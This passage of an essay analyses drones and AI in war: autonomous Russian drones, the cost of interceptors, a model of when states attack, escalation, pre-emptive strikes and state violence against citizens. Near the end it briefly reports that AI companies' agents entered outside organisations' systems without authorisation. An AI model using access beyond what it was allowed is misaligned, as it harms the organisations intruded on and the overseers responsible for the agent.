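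People still choose the target in most of these attacks, though software handles more of the process each year. Russia was experimenting with letting software choose the target when one of its drones killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Operators sent the drone towards that station, and its software, which they had reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, picked the target at the end. The attack happened on 6 July, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, though The Week dates it to August, when The New York Times reported on it.

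Investigators had found the same kind of evidence in other Russian drones: a small NVIDIA computer, code listing the objects to attack, and no antenna for a pilot's signals. That makes it harder to argue that someone was secretly steering them, although most of the evidence comes from Ukraine. The computer costs a few hundred dollars. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that NVIDIA doesn't sell it in Russia, but resellers do.

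Ukraine may go further. It launched almost 800 drones at Russia in a single attack in August, according to the introduction to Gordon's *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026). It also reportedly planned to close Moscow's airports by sending about 1,000 autonomous drones every night. The drones would find their targets by comparing their camera views with stored maps. As of late August, Ukraine had not carried out the plan.

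A typical armed group is probably more likely than a typical state to use its attack drones. Most governments that own them are at peace, whereas an armed group usually gets them because it is already fighting. But a state at war uses vastly more drones. Russia has sent up to 1,000 Shahed-type drones into Ukraine in one night, according to The Kyiv Independent's *War in Iran has used up half of US Patriot and THAAD*. No armed group operates on this scale, and those in Colombia carried out far fewer drone attacks in all of 2025.

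### The price of shooting drones down

After the United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran sent drones at military bases, ports and oil facilities across the Gulf. *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates had counted 689 of them by 2 March, along with 174 ballistic missiles and eight cruise missiles. The next table compares the price of those drones, if all were Shaheds, with the price of firing one interceptor at each.

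| Weapon | Price each | Multiple of a Shahed's price | Price of 689 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-136 drone | $35,000 | 1 | $24 million |
| Coyote interceptor | $125,000 | 3.6 | $86 million |
| Patriot interceptor | $4 million | 114 | $2.8 billion |

The comparison makes the drones look more cost-effective than they are, because most never arrive. In the data used in CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*, about 90% of Shahed-type drones failed to reach their targets in Ukraine. At that rate, each hit costs the attacker about $350,000. If the defender fires ten Patriots at ten drones and stops nine, it pays about $4.4 million for each hit it prevents. That is worth paying if the drone was heading for an expensive radar or a crowded barracks, but not if it was heading for an empty warehouse. With Coyotes, each prevented hit would cost about $140,000.

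A defender can run out of interceptors long before it runs out of money. Lockheed Martin made about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025, fewer than the drones the Emirates counted in the first few days of the war. The New Republic's *Trump’s Iran War Somehow Makes Missile Shortage Even Worse* cites a Reuters report that Iran can make about 10,000 drones a month. By late July the United States had used about 65% of its Patriots, according to ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026), and a new order takes about three and a half years to arrive. Many of the Patriots were used against ballistic missiles rather than drones, but each one used on a Shahed drone is unavailable to stop a more dangerous weapon.

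Ukraine has therefore developed drones that intercept other drones. If these work well, the defender may no longer pay much more than the attacker, although Ukraine still needs Patriot interceptors against ballistic missiles.

The American defences mostly held. Park judges in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that Iran's attacks caused casualties and extensive damage to bases but did not weaken American and allied operations. In the worst confirmed attack on American troops, on 1 March, a drone went through the roof of a command post in Kuwait and killed six.

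Iran has no nuclear weapons, yet it attacked Israel and American bases, and Ukraine regularly bombs Russia. Israel, the United States and Russia all have nuclear weapons, but none of them prevented these attacks by threatening nuclear retaliation. Such a threat is hard to believe in response to a small attack, such as one that damages a warehouse.

Rich states use cheap drones too. The United States copied the Shahed, got the copy through procurement in 18 months, and used it in the first wave of attacks on Iran. Horowitz and Kahn think every army will need such weapons.

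### When attacking costs less

A government thinking of attacking has to weigh what it would gain against what it would lose. In simplified form, it attacks if:

B > C + L + a × R

B is the expected gain, C is the attack's cost in money, and L is the political damage to the attacker from losing its own soldiers. The chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates is a, and R is the damage from that retaliation. The table uses invented numbers for an attack that would bring a gain of 100.

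| Attack | Money (C) | Own soldiers (L) | Expected retaliation (a × R) | Total | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid with crewed aircraft | 20 | 50 | 90% × 50 = 45 | 115 | No |
| Raid with drones | 5 | 0 | 90% × 50 = 45 | 50 | Yes |
| Cyberattack that is hard to trace | 5 | 0 | 20% × 50 = 10 | 15 | Yes |
| Nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state | 20 | 0 | 90% × 10,000 = 9,000 | 9,020 | No |

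A lower price makes little difference to the decision whether to use nuclear weapons, because almost all of the loss comes from retaliation. Even if the bombs were free, the total loss would still be 9,000. But for a drone raid, the savings in money and lives are large enough to change the decision.

Fakti.bg's *US Have Lost Nearly 70 Drones in War with Iran* gives an estimate that the United States has lost nearly 70 drones, worth more than $20 million each, in its campaign against Iran. The losses total about $1.4 billion, but the drones carried no pilots, so the government does not have to explain their loss to grieving families.

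Doubt about who attacked also helps the attacker, because a government can't easily retaliate without clear evidence of who was responsible. After unexplained drone attacks on important sites in Europe in 2025, the Latvian agency concluded that the attacks had benefited Russia whether or not Moscow was behind them.

### Can drones keep a conflict small?

Some political scientists think that uncrewed weapons can also prevent escalation, because losing a machine creates less pressure for revenge. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump prepared a retaliatory strike but called it off, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

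Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this idea with military officers in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). The officers were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft into danger, but they responded less severely when the enemy shot down a drone. The overall risk of war depends on both effects. If drones triple the number of clashes and halve the chance that each one leads to war, the risk rises by half. If they triple the clashes but cut that chance to a fifth of what it was, the risk falls by 40%.

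Nobody knows the real numbers, and recent wars provide evidence for both answers. In May 2025, India and Pakistan attacked each other with drones and missiles for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. Drones may have given both governments a way to retaliate without risking pilots, but neither had used them against the other on that scale before. The Latvian agency thinks drones have made a decisive breakthrough in Ukraine less likely for either side. That may limit how far the war spreads, but it also allows the killing to continue for years.

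Kempkey and colleagues think AI could weaken what kept earlier conflicts contained. In the Cold War, a superpower that armed a foreign group could deny responsibility for what the group did, and its rival could pretend to believe the denial. Orders also took time to reach the fighters, so the superpower had a chance to restrain them. Autonomous weapons and faster decisions make both denial and restraint harder. The Cipher Brief makes a similar point about drones that identify targets faster than people can. A government with hours to respond may discover that an attack was a mistake, but it won't have time to if it relies on software to respond in seconds.

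### Restraint depends on the weapon

| Weapon | Use by states since 1945 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | None in war |
| Biological | No confirmed large attack |
| Chemical | Several wars, including Iraq's against Iran and Syria's civil war |
| Attack drones | Daily in some wars |
| Cyberattacks | Routine, though mostly for spying |

States have shown most restraint with the weapons that can kill the most people, but chemical weapons are an exception. Iraq used them repeatedly against Iran in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with them in Halabja in 1988. Syria's government killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in 2013, far more than Aum Shinrikyo killed with the same nerve agent.

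In most of these attacks, the victims couldn't retaliate in kind. Germany and Britain both had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, and neither used it on the other's soldiers. But Germany murdered millions of people in its camps, most of them in gas chambers. These victims had no army to retaliate for them, and the taboo against gas didn't protect them.

For AI, this suggests that states would be most careful with a weapon whose victim could respond in kind, such as an engineered pathogen, which might also spread back to the attacker's own population. They have much less reason to be careful with a drone or a program that disables a power station. A government may consider cutting off electricity for a few hours a minor attack, though people in hospital could die. If a cyberattack could shut down a whole country for months, the victim might treat it like a nuclear attack,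 and fear of retaliation could restrain states as it does with nuclear weapons. No state has yet tried an attack that large, so we don't know whether victims would respond that way or whether the fear of it would deter attackers.

### A world with only a few owners

If only a few states have the strongest AI, fewer pairs of them could go to war. Nine states form 36 pairs, while three states form only three. But each of those three rivalries could decide which state dominates the others, which gives every government a reason to race for stronger AI.

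War speeds up the arms race because countries learn which weapons work. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share what they learn on the battlefield. Russia now aims to make up to 1,000 Shahed-type drones a day, according to Horowitz and Kahn. A government that sees a rival doing this has less time to test its own weapons before sending them to the front, and may accept less reliable ones.

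The race becomes more dangerous if AI weakens the threat of retaliation that has kept nuclear states from attacking one another. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes systems that could find submarines anywhere in the ocean, locate mobile missile launchers, or shoot down the missiles that survived a first strike. A state with all of these could attack a nuclear-armed rival and expect little retaliation. Such systems are speculative, and one breakthrough might not be enough, because the rival would try to hide its missiles better, build more of them or deliver its warheads some other way.

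A government that thinks a rival might soon make the breakthrough may attack first. Suppose it sees a 30% chance that the rival will soon be able to dominate it, which would mean a loss of 100. The expected loss is 30. If a war now would mean a loss of 20, the government attacks, even though there is a 70% chance that the danger would never have come. The rival could promise not to abuse its new power, but nobody could hold it to the promise once it had that power.

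People have made this argument about nuclear weapons since the 1940s. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it became too strong. Many historians, however, think he mainly wanted to threaten war so that Moscow would accept international control of the bomb. Governments later considered similar attacks on China and Pakistan, and carried them out against Iraq, Syria and Iran. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends on the same willingness to strike first.

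The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how deadly a mistake about another state's weapons can be. The United States and its allies justified it largely by Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Iraq turned out to have no active programme, and more than 100,000 civilians died in the war and the violence that followed. AI would be easier to misjudge than a weapons programme, since ordinary and military data centres can hold the same chips. Keeping the number of owners small may therefore require the kind of attacks it is meant to prevent.

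### Against their own people

Governments have often been most dangerous to the people they rule, a threat that the first half of the original claim leaves out when it divides the world into states and everyone else. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered 169 million people outside combat between 1900 and 1987. Many scholars think that figure is far too high, but even a tenth of it would be many times the number of people terrorists have killed.

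A ruler has always needed people to carry out the killing, and they sometimes refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Autonomous weapons would never refuse for reasons of conscience. The ruler would still need technicians to maintain them, but far fewer people than an army needs, and a few hundred people are easier to keep loyal.

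Governments could also use AI to find opponents before they organise. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian government impossible to remove. A government could do much of this surveillance without weapons, using cameras, phone records and software that reads private messages, which cost little compared with a large network of informers.

Governments have already killed civilians in their own countries with remotely piloted drones. In January 2022 an Ethiopian government drone hit a camp for displaced people in Tigray and killed more than 50 of them, according to aid workers. Foreign governments condemned the attack, but the victims had no other state to retaliate for them.

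Wider access to weapons could protect people from a violent state as well as endanger them. Groups fighting Myanmar's military government have used cheap drones against an army with jets and artillery. They might have lost more ground if drones had been available only to states. This makes a state monopoly on weapons less attractive to people who live under a violent state, but it doesn't justify arming everyone, because some of these groups have also harmed civilians.

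### Attacks nobody meant to make

Russian operators sent a drone to attack a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, using software to control how it carried out the attack. The software failed to steer the drone around a building near the station, and it exploded before reaching the propane tanks, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

Gordon recounts that in 2026 AI companies' own agents got into outside organisations' systems without authorisation, so an attack can happen without the weapon's holder intending it.

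States make such mistakes without AI, especially when they expect an attack. In January 2020, hours after firing missiles at American troops in Iraq, Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. Iranian investigators said that an air-defence operator had mistaken it for a missile and fired without permission. Better software might have recognised the airliner, but software allowed to fire on its own could have made the same mistake faster.
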